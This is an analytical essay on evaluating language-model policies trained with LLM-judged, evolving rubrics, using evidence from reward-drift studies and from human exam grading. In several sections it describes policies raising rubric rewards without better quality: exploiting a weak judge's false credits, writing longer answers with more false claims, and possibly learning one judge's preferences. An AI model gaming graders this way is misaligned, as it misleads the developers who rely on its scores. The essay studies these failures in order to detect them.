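| Before reinforcement learning | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 54.5 |
| After 1,000 steps with GPT models | 85.8 | 42.2 | 70.2 | 40.1 | 59.6 |
| After 1,000 steps with Qwen3-8B | 85.3 | 39.7 | 69.2 | 39.1 | 58.3 |

The reported gain of 4.4 points relies on a printed starting average of 53.9, but the four starting scores average 54.5. The gain is therefore about 3.9 points, and most of it comes from SQAv2. On the other three tests, scores rose by 1.6, 0.7 and 0.1 points. With the GPT models, the same three scores rose by 4.1, 1.7 and 1.1 points.

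SQAv2 grades citations as well as content. In the full 4,000-step run with GPT models, the two citation measures rose by 25.2 and 20.0 points, while rubric coverage and answer precision rose by 11.0 and 7.8. If the run with Qwen3-8B followed the same pattern, much of its gain came from better citations. A judge can check a citation against the retrieved text without knowing more about the subject than the policy does, so SQAv2 may be an unusually safe task for a shared judge.

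Self-preference is unlikely to explain the gain, because other models graded at least two of the tests (Gemini 2.5 Flash for SQAv2 and GPT-4.1-mini for ResearchQA). No average score fell, so a shared judge doesn't immediately ruin training. But the permanent rubrics may have protected the policy. According to Shao and colleagues' appendix, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the initial rubrics, and the paper doesn't mention new ones for this run. Some prompts came with rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues' dataset. A policy trained only on criteria from its own starting model could drift more.

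### Higher rewards for worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments with fixed rubrics provide the most detailed evidence that rubric rewards can rise without a matching rise in quality.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the answers with the same rubrics. On the starting model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of criteria in both subjects.

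Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. They calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

$$E_t=\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited and 0 otherwise, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. The sum covers all test prompts.

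| Subject and training judge | Newly credited points that the panel rejected |
|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

These shares are much higher than the judges' ordinary error rates because they leave out everything the policy could already do. Suppose the policy learns to meet 60 new criteria in one period, and the judge wrongly credits it with another 40. Then 40% of the new credits are false. If the policy later learns only 20 while the judge still makes 40 mistakes, the share rises to 67%. The share can therefore rise because learning has slowed, even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before.

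Learning did slow. With GPT-4o-mini in medicine, the panel's average reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The training reward kept rising almost to the end, so it gave no reason to stop. HealthBench scores also rose, from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, and then fell to 0.277. With GPT-OSS-120B, HealthBench scores reached 0.319 at step 350 and were still 0.316 at step 450.

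Larger policies had the same problem. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, the share of false credits rose by about 25 percentage points for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies earned higher rewards from the panel, but their new credits were no more trustworthy.

In 36% of the 53,447 false credits examined, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer implied or left unsupported. In the remaining 29%, the answer covered a related idea or the general topic but not the exact point. The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of errors was almost the same for both judges.

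Splitting criteria into single requirements would prevent some of these errors, but an answer could then miss a critical requirement and make up the points on easy ones. To avoid this, a developer can check each requirement separately but give credit for a group only when the answer meets every requirement in it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this conjunctive grouping.

### What stronger judges did not fix

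Even the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B got worse in ways that its rubrics didn't cover. When the panel of three models judged answers to 500 prompts with the rubric, it preferred this policy to the original model 85.8% of the time. Without the rubric, it preferred the original 78.4% of the time.

| Measure, judged without the rubric | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
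| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

With the stronger training judge, overall quality fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. Even in the best case, science with that judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

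The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a safety warning, while less than 9% rewarded being correct or avoiding a fault. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and fault-avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

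Longer answers contained more false claims, but the proportion of false claims was almost unrelated to how many inclusion criteria an answer met. The policy may have just made more claims, with about the same chance of error in each. The additional false claims still matter to a patient who acts on one of them.

The size of the preference for the original model depends partly on how the researchers set up the comparison. They told the judges to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalizes a policy that has learned to write long answers. The researchers checked the panel against human experts on individual criteria, but not on overall preferences. They also ran each training configuration only once.

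Fuller rubrics might help, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train with any. They propose adding penalties, changing the weights and updating rubrics during training as next steps. Their HealthBench results don't test fuller rubrics either. About 22% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics is for correctness or avoiding faults, and overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. But the extra penalties can't have caused this smaller fall, because the policy hadn't trained on those rubrics and the judges who found it didn't see them. Answers to the HealthBench questions also grew less, by 1.7 times.

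*RubricArmor* repairs defects in rubrics before training, so it can't fix criteria that a model writes later. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random part of the rubric at every step, so the policy can't keep training on the same criteria. This may make the rubric harder to exploit, but it doesn't add a penalty that the rubric lacks.

A changing rubric can correct a policy's faults if its writer looks for them. In a small experiment, Shao and colleagues trained a policy on a single request for a survey of a research field. Some of its answers turned into Python code, a fault the starting rubric didn't cover. RLER, their method for updating the rubric during training, added criteria against irrelevant code, and the policy then produced less of it than one trained with a fixed rubric. The fault was easy to find because only some answers had it. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*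 instructs its model to give every new criterion a positive weight, which could make a rubric that already rewards answers for what they include even more one-sided. But a criterion with a positive weight can still reward the absence of a fault, so the wording of a criterion matters more than the sign of its weight.

### How far changing rubrics have drifted

Few experiments measure drift directly. Most experiments on changing rubrics compare the finished policies, which can improve even while some of the criteria get worse. Guan and colleagues came closer to measuring drift by tracking how the share of invalid criteria grew during training.

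Chen and colleagues also found that the share of RACE's rubric criteria that were only short labels fell from 20.9% to 9.9%, while the share naming a concrete expected value rose from 10.1% to 18.0%. More specific criteria are easier to apply consistently, but they can still be wrong. In their analysis of EvoLM, the share of rubrics in a valid format rose from 70% to 99% between steps 200 and 600, but the share of groups with no spread fell by only five percentage points, so the improvement in format did little to restore the training signal.

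Shao and colleagues found that higher training rewards usually went with better test results within a single run, but across runs, the model with the highest training reward wasn't always the best on the tests. They suggest that policies may have learned the preferences of one judge, though the tests also used different tasks and rubrics. Comparing the final rewards of two runs is therefore a poor way to choose between their anchors.

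### When two sides score each other

Researchers in evolutionary computing met the same problem long before language models. In competitive coevolution, a program evolves two populations by scoring the members of each against the other. In *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (2001), Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack studied how this can fail. The competitors they evolved were just numbers or pairs of numbers, so they could always see whether real quality was rising.

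When one population got far ahead, every contest had the same result, so selection could no longer favor better competitors, and random mutations made them worse. This is the coevolutionary version of a saturated rubric. In other experiments, the way contests were decided led competitors to improve on one quality and neglect another. Scores could also stay level while real quality rose or fell, because each side was scored only against the other.

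Contests can also produce cycles, for example when a judge compares two answers only on the quality where they differ least, a rule like one Watson and Pollack used.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Y | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Z | 3 | 5 | 8 |

X beats Y on clarity, Z beats X on accuracy, and Y beats Z on clarity. If a developer starts with Y as the reference answer and always replaces the reference with an answer that beats it, the reference goes from Y to X to Z and back to Y. Every replacement wins its comparison, yet the total falls from 13 to 8 before it recovers.

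Real judges don't follow such a simple rule, but they may pay attention to different qualities in different pairs. The developer can catch this kind of cycle by keeping every old reference answer. Z beats X, but comparing Z with Y would show that Z is worse than an answer the developer has already used.

### Human judges shift too

Using human graders wouldn't remove the problem, because their standards also depend on what they have seen. David Levari and colleagues showed this in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018). In one experiment, people judged whether each of a long series of dots, ranging from purple to blue, was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, people began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

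The same thing happened with more complex judgments. As threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. As unethical research proposals became rare, they began to reject harmless ones. In the experiments with dots, the change happened even when the researchers warned people about it, or told them to stay consistent and paid them for doing so.

As serious errors become rare, an essay grader may likewise start to treat small ones as serious. This would raise the standard without anyone deciding to. A panel choosing new exemplars could then hold them to a higher standard than the old ones while believing the standard was the same.

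Peter Yeates and colleagues found a similar effect among doctors who assess trainees. In *Effect of Exposure to Good vs Poor Medical Trainee Performance on Attending Physician Ratings of Subsequent Performances* (2012), they randomly assigned 41 experienced physicians to watch videos of either three good or three poor performances by trainees interviewing patients. All the physicians then rated the same three borderline performances on a six-point scale.

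Physicians who had just seen good performances gave borderline performances an average score of 2.7, while those who had seen poor ones gave the same borderline videos 3.4. The first group gave failing scores in 55% of their ratings and the second in 24%.

The scale described performance relative to expectations, and the physicians had no scored videos for comparison. Exemplars might have reduced the difference. Even so, the result makes it more plausible that the school district's panel, having just read strong recent essays, would choose slightly better samples every time. Mixing old and new scripts in random order, without dates, would give every panel member a similar range of work to compare.

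## Testing whether higher scores on new anchors mean better outputs

A developer can run the least resource-intensive tests with saved files and a judge model, and reserve experts' time for the questions those tests leave unresolved.

### Scoring every saved policy under every saved rubric

Suppose a developer trains a medical model from June to October, rewrites its rubric twice, and saves the policy and the rubric at each stage. In October, the three saved policies answer the same 500 questions, and one judge scores every answer under all three rubrics. The table shows invented average scores, with two possible results for the October policy.

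| Policy | June rubric | August rubric | October rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| August | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| October, if it improved overall | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| October, if it improved only on the newest rubric | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The training log would look the same either way, because it records only each policy's score under the rubric in use at the time (0.80, 0.74 and 0.77). The two results differ in the other scores. If the October policy improved overall, it keeps its score under the June rubric and gains under both newer ones. In the last row, it gains only under the rubric it has just trained on, and loses most of what the August policy had gained under the June rubric.

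Scores are comparable only within a column, because the rubrics differ in difficulty. The most useful scores come from rubrics newer than the policy. The October rubric didn't exist when the August policy was in training, so the rise from 0.40 to 0.58 is good evidence that the August policy was better than the June one. It isn't conclusive, because the model that wrote the October rubric was given later outputs, and the rubric may reward habits that the August policy already had.

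This test takes 1,500 answers and 4,500 gradings. For comparison, Tian and colleagues made 92,176 calls to the judge and rubric-writing models while training one policy for each of their three types of video.

The developer has to plan for the test before training starts. OnlineRubrics begins a new list of criteria at every step, and RLER deletes criteria that stop distinguishing between reports, so the old criteria are lost unless the developer saves them. Methods that use a separate rubric for each prompt also have no rubrics for the 500 test questions. The rubric writer can create rubrics for these questions at each stage from that stage's answers, as long as the policy never trains on them.

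The judge used in this test should differ from the one used in training, because a policy that has learned to exploit the training judge's mistakes could score higher with that judge under every rubric, old and new.

Some differences in score will be due to chance. Shao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the same HealthBench answers twice, and the average score changed by only 0.16 points. But when GPT-4.1 answered the same 900 questions twice, the scores for individual questions differed by 17.1 points on average. Over 500 questions, that much variation would typically make two runs of the same policy differ by about 1 point. The developer should therefore ignore differences below about 0.02 in the table, and spend any extra money on more questions rather than repeated grading.

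Policies that search the web also vary because search results change. When Shao and colleagues repeated a set of Google queries a week later, only about six of the top ten results were the same. A developer who saves just the policy can't recreate its old reports exactly, so it makes sense to save the reports and the documents they cite as well.

Tian and colleagues in effect ran a small version of this test when they followed up on the criteria that RARE had replaced. The table shows the average scores of new scripts at two points in training.

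| New scripts sampled | Old criteria | Replacement criteria |
|---|---|---|
| End of the first pass | 94.3% | 90.6% |
| End of training | 95.7% | 93.1% |

Scores rose in both columns for each type of video. The policy kept improving on the old criteria even though they no longer earned it any reward on those requests, which is what a developer hopes to see. However, the training judge assigned the scores, so the policy could have raised both columns by getting better at exploiting that judge.

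No version of the table can show a fault that goes undetected under every rubric, such as the extra false claims that Mahmoud and colleagues found in longer answers.

### When the score on an old criterion falls

In the last row of the invented table, the October policy scores 0.81 under the June rubric, down from the August policy's 0.92. The policy may have lost a skill, or the June rubric may have been wrong. Suppose that, to meet one of the rubric's criteria, any answer about a sore throat must recommend antibiotics. Most sore throats are viral, so a policy that learns to explain this instead will lose marks for giving better advice.

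A correct criterion can also be a poor test of work from another period. *Fifty years of A-level mathematics* (Jones, Wheadon and colleagues, 2016) describes an early example from A-levels, the exams British pupils take before university. In a 1980 study, examiners used the 1973 criteria to grade mathematics scripts from 1963 and 1973. The syllabus had changed, so the examiners ignored strengths in the 1963 scripts that no longer fitted the criteria. Similarly, the June policy's score under the October rubric could be low partly because the newer rubric doesn't mention some good qualities of that policy's outputs.

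A criterion's score can fall only because of how the developer chose the criterion. RARE retires a criterion after eight perfect scripts, which a policy can produce by luck. If the policy's next scripts average 95%, the drop from 100% doesn't mean that the policy has become worse. The scores in the invented table don't have this problem because they come from new answers by every policy.

To interpret a fall, the developer can collect questions on which the August policy met a criterion and the October policy didn't. An expert reads both answers without knowing which policy wrote which, and decides whether the criterion is correct and whether the answer that misses it is worse. The developer should mix in questions where the October policy did better on the criterion, so the expert can't tell which policy wrote an answer by checking whether it meets the criterion.

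If the criterion is correct and the newer answers are worse, the developer should restore it to the training rubric. If the criterion is wrong, the developer should remove it from the old rubric and recalculate that column. A criterion may also be correct but minor, and the newer answers may omit it to make room for something more important. The developer then has to decide how much weight to give it. Nurse practitioners needed 18 minutes to judge one edit to a hospital summary. At that rate, 50 of these cases would take 15 hours.

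### Checking a chain of comparisons

Another inexpensive test compares the policies' answers directly, without a rubric. Suppose policy 1 beats the original policy 75% of the time, and policy 2 beats policy 1 75% of the time. How often should policy 2 beat the original?

The formula that reward models use to predict a labeller's choice, known as the Bradley-Terry model, gives an answer. It assigns each policy a single strength, and the difference between two strengths determines the odds of winning. Adding two differences multiplies the odds:

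$$\frac{0.75}{0.25}\times\frac{0.75}{0.25}=9,\qquad \frac{9}{1+9}=0.90$$

Policy 2 should therefore beat the original 90% of the time. If each 75% win rate comes from 400 comparisons, the predicted rate could range from about 87% to 93% because of sampling error. A judge that reversed one verdict in ten at random would lower the predicted rate only to 86%.

Suppose the developer compares policy 2 with the original and finds that policy 2 wins only 60% of the time. Policy 1 won more often against the original, even though policy 2 usually beats policy 1. Either policy 2 has become much worse on some questions, or the judge is rewarding different qualities in different comparisons. The developer can break the results down by type of question to see where policy 2 loses.

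A result between 75% and 90% is less worrying, because a policy's advantage can vary from question to question. For example, each new policy might always beat the previous one on the same half of the questions and give equally good answers on the other half, where it would win half the time. It would then win 75% of the time overall, and policy 2 would also beat the original 75% of the time, without any drift. But if policy 2 is at least as good as policy 1 on every question, and the judge applies one consistent idea of quality, policy 2 can't do worse than policy 1 against the original.

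Passing this test doesn't show that the policies improved. If the judge prefers longer answers and each policy writes longer ones than the last, the results could easily be 75%, 75% and 90%.

The developer can extend the test by keeping an archive of past opponents. Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew introduced this idea to competitive coevolution in 1997. They kept the best competitor from each generation in a "hall of fame" and tested new competitors against a sample from it, so that a new one couldn't succeed just by exploiting its current opponents.

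Comparing every pair of ten saved policies would take 45 sets of comparisons. Comparing each policy only with the one before it would take nine, but could miss a cycle. Testing each new policy against up to three earlier ones, which should always include the original, would take 24. Old policies eventually lose too often to measure progress, but a sudden loss to one would still be a clear warning.

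### England's National Reference Test

A policy can improve while its training rubrics change, and only a measure from outside the rubrics can separate the two effects on its scores. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, has a similar problem with GCSEs, the exams pupils take at about 16. Exam boards write new papers every year, so higher marks could mean better pupils or easier questions.

Ofqual therefore pays a research foundation to run a separate National Reference Test in English and mathematics. More than 13,000 pupils from over 330 schools took it between 20 February and 9 March 2026 (Burge and Benson, *National Reference Test Results Digest 2026*). The first test, in 2017, set the baseline for detecting later changes.

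Ofqual's *The 2026 National Reference Test* (2026) reports a long-term trend of slightly improved attainment in mathematics, but not in English. That year, Ofqual told exam boards to take the results into account when setting some grade boundaries in GCSE mathematics. It did not do so for English, where its *National Reference Test annual statement 2026* (2026) found no "clear, sustained change". Its *National Reference Test annual statement 2025* (2025) had announced no adjustment in either subject.

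Waiting for a sustained change is sensible because even a large sample is noisy. If half the pupils take each subject and 70% of them reach a certain level, the sampling error is about 0.6 percentage points. The error is larger in practice because pupils at the same school tend to be alike. A small real improvement might therefore take several years to detect.

A developer can do the same by having every saved policy answer a fixed set of questions that is never used in training. The set also shouldn't be used to choose which policy to keep, because the best score among many policies on one test is partly luck. Some of the questions need to be too hard for today's policy, or the test will saturate as well.

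The conditions also have to stay the same. Jones and colleagues describe a university that used the same diagnostic mathematics test in 1991 and 2001. Students in the 1991 group who had failed their A-level did about as well as students in the 2001 group with a B. But in 1991 the university tested only students it considered at risk, while by 2001 it tested everyone on courses with a lot of mathematics. The researcher who reported the results warned that they weren't evidence of falling standards. A developer would make the equivalent mistake by comparing policies with different search or word limits.

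### Comparing A-level scripts across five decades

A fixed test can't help if nobody started one at the time. Jones and colleagues wanted to know whether an A-level mathematics grade still meant what it had in the 1960s, but they had only an archive of old scripts.

They chose 66 scripts from 1964, 1968, 1996 and 2012, each securely within grade A, B or E (the lowest pass). To hide the dates, they retyped all the questions, and one researcher copied out all the answers. They also removed the marks and examiners' comments, then divided the scripts into 546 answers to single questions.

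The judges were 20 mathematics PhD students, each of whom had to pass a two-hour exam of questions from the papers. The researchers avoided professional examiners, who might have recognised the old papers and expected them to be harder. Each judge saw 250 pairs of answers and chose which answer in each pair came from the better mathematician. A statistical model turned the 5,000 choices into a single ranking. The researchers questioned the judges afterwards and found that none had guessed the purpose of the study.

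The judges thought that A-level maths standards had declined since the 1960s, but there was no evidence of a decline since the 1990s. Linford, in *A-level maths standards not as good as the 1960s*, a report for the newspaper Schools Week, says that a modern B was equivalent to an E in the 1960s. The study compared work given the same grade, so it measured a change in what the grade meant, not in how good pupils were overall.

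Studies of shorter periods had disagreed. The 1980 study reported that any shift between 1963 and 1973 was negligible, and official reviews reported a slight decline from 1995 to 1998 and none from then until 2007. But a study that compared A-level grades with scores on a separate ability test suggested that the mathematics standard fell by more than three grades between 1988 and 2006, although the syllabus changed a lot in that time and the test changed slightly. Results from different methods are hard to combine, so Jones and colleagues compared the decades directly. The archive had no scripts from the 1970s or 1980s, however, so they couldn't tell whether the standard fell gradually or all at once. A developer who saves only the first and latest policies won't be able to tell how a change happened either.

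The study averaged only six scripts for each combination of year and grade. Loughborough University (2016) discloses that AQA, one of the boards that set A-levels, funded it. The results also depend on what mathematicians value today. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars consider comparisons over time flawed because syllabuses and experts' values both change.

The pupils had also answered different questions. A judge may prefer a complete answer to an easy question over a partial answer to a hard one, which would make candidates who sat easier papers look better. In a follow-up designed to detect this bias, judges compared the answers of an imaginary candidate who got everything right. If the candidates from one period had looked better only because their questions were easier, the order of the years should have reversed.

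A developer can avoid this problem completely by having a saved policy answer today's questions, whereas nobody can ask the pupils of 1964 to sit the 2012 paper. Hiding the source of an answer is harder with models than with handwritten answers. A developer can give all the answers the same layout, but a policy's choice of words may still identify it, and in a film script the wording is part of the quality.

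### How three published methods were checked

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (OnlineRubrics) has the simplest check. It set aside 487 general prompts and 332 expert ones, with human-written rubrics that never changed and contained none of the new criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no role in training, judged the answers. The resulting scores are in effect the first column of a policy-by-rubric table, and they rose, so training on the extra criteria didn't come at the expense of the original ones.

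The column can't show whether the new criteria captured qualities that the human rubrics missed. To test this, the researchers also had the judge compare whole answers, and the two measures disagreed on the expert prompts.

| Criteria added to the human rubric | Score on the human rubric | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 51.8% |
| From single responses | 40.9 | 57.1% |
| From pairs, control from before training | 41.4 | 61.0% |
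| From pairs, control from previous step | 41.5 | 56.5% |

The last version got the highest rubric score but a lower win rate than the other two versions with added criteria. With 332 prompts, the sampling error on each win rate is nearly 3 points, so the order of those three versions could be due to chance. Both measures support adding criteria of some kind, but they provide little evidence that, on these prompts, comparing pairs is better than reading single responses.

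*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* also tested possible training judges against people's verdicts on individual criteria, using 500 expert prompts and 500 general ones. All the judges were less accurate on the expert prompts. The test was useful for choosing a judge, but people's verdicts on individual criteria can't show which whole answer they would prefer.

RARE's main test is less independent, because GPT-5.4 scored the scripts and had also written the users' requests, the first rubrics and every revision. It scored each script from 0 to 2 on twelve fixed metrics, which cover how well the script fulfils the request, whether the story makes sense, whether someone could film it, and whether it works as drama. The static and changing rubrics started out the same, so a general bias towards scripts that fit GPT-5.4's preferences should have helped the policies trained with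 either. But the policy trained with RARE also trained on the revisions, which exposed it to more of GPT-5.4's preferences and could have widened its lead.

To address this, Tian and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 compare the finished scripts blind, in both orders, for all 596 requests. Both judges preferred the RARE scripts to the static-rubric scripts for every type of video, and more than 80% of their preferences stayed the same when the order changed. Claude Sonnet 5's preference is more valuable evidence because it had no part in writing the rubrics.

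They also asked five computer science PhD students to compare 60 pairs of scripts, with three students reading each pair. RARE won 38 pairs and lost 13, and the other nine were ties or had no majority. Counting each of those nine as half a win gives RARE a score of 70.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 60.0% to 80.8%. The students agreed with one another fairly well.

This is good evidence that the improvement didn't only reflect GPT-5.4's preferences, but it has limits. The students weren't scriptwriters. Tian and colleagues told them to consider the same four qualities the metrics covered, so the vote couldn't easily reveal a quality the metrics had left out. The scripts came from only one of the four training runs. The baseline was the static rubrics written separately for each request, which had done slightly worse on the metrics than the shared static rubrics.

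Comparing unrelated models on these metrics requires more caution. RARE's 4-billion-parameter policy scored 75.8, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67.4. Claude got over 99% for developing the request with relevant detail, but only 33–37% for covering what the user asked for and 22–26% for the ending. Scripts that stopped partway through would produce this pattern, and the test had a length limit of 8,192 tokens. Human readers didn't compare these two models, so the scores alone are weak evidence that the smaller one writes better scripts.

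Shao and colleagues evaluated DR Tulu on four public tests, with rubrics that people had written or checked. Two of the tests used judges that also had a role in training. GPT-4.1-mini judged both the training outputs and ResearchQA, and GPT-4.1 wrote the changing criteria and judged HealthBench. The full training run raised scores by an average of 11.0 points on those two tests and 11.2 on the two that Gemini models judged. If DR Tulu had learned to write what the two GPT models score highly, its gains should have been larger on the tests they judged. The tests differ in other ways, so the similar gains are only modest reassurance.

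DR Tulu also shows why training reward can't replace an outside test. Most runs began with a model that had learned from GPT-5's example answers. One run skipped that stage and began with Qwen3-8B. It earned the highest training reward but did far worse on the tests. Shao and colleagues, who also tracked the reward from the permanent rubrics alone, don't attribute the mismatch to the changing criteria. One cause they suggest is that when all of a weak model's answers are poor, the judge may choose among them by superficial features.

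### Outputs that no available expert can rank

All of these tests need a judge who can recognise the better output. If no available expert can do this, a developer may still be able to check parts of it. A programmer can run code without understanding every line, and a reader who can't rank two film scripts can check whether a script that was supposed to have no dialogue contains any.

DR Tulu includes a test of this kind for medical genetics. It has 47 questions about 24 disease-causing gene variants, such as how a variant does its damage. Specialists had already established the key facts, and two of them agreed on each answer. GPT-4.1 checked how many of those facts a report contained and what proportion of the report's cited claims were fully supported by their sources. Neither check requires anyone to rank whole reports. The second also works on questions that nobody has answered yet,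 although a report can cite every source correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

Experts who can't say which of two reports is better may still find errors in them. Two experts working separately can also estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose one finds 12 errors in a report, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second expert found half of the 12 errors the first expert found. If the second expert also found half of all the errors in the report, there are 20 in total. Together the two experts found 16, so about 4 remain.

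This estimate assumes that all errors are equally easy to find and that the experts don't share blind spots. It misses errors too subtle for either expert to find, so the true total could be much higher. A falling error count is also weak evidence of progress if the newer policy's mistakes are harder to see. The developer can plant known errors of varying subtlety and measure how many the experts catch, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

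Some claims can be settled later by experiment. One of DR Tulu's genetics reports concluded that a variant linked to a severe form of migraine probably makes certain nerve channels overactive. The report acknowledged that the search had found no direct measurements of the variant's effect, and it listed laboratory experiments that would supply them. Those experiments would show whether the conclusion is right, regardless of what any judge thought of the report.

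Later outcomes can be slow and expensive to collect. Suppose a new medical model reduces a complication from 2% of patients to 1.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a trial would have to randomly assign about 10,800 patients to the old model and as many to the new one. The developer would probably have replaced both models by the time the results came in.

The results would still be useful for choosing between anchors. The developer could score the old answers under every saved rubric and see which rubric best predicted how patients did. A rubric that predicted outcomes well for several past models is a better starting point for the next revision than one that only gave their answers different scores. It could fail, though, on a new model whose answers differ in some way that never mattered before.

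None of these methods can rank two outputs whose differences have no checkable consequences. Two film scripts may both fulfil the request and contain no mistakes, and audience figures for the finished films would depend heavily on the actors and marketing. Two treatment plans may lead to equally long lives but have different side effects. Which plan is better depends on what each patient wants, so more expertise wouldn't settle it. A developer can still use the old anchors to check that such outputs haven't become worse, but has no basis for scoring one higher than the other.
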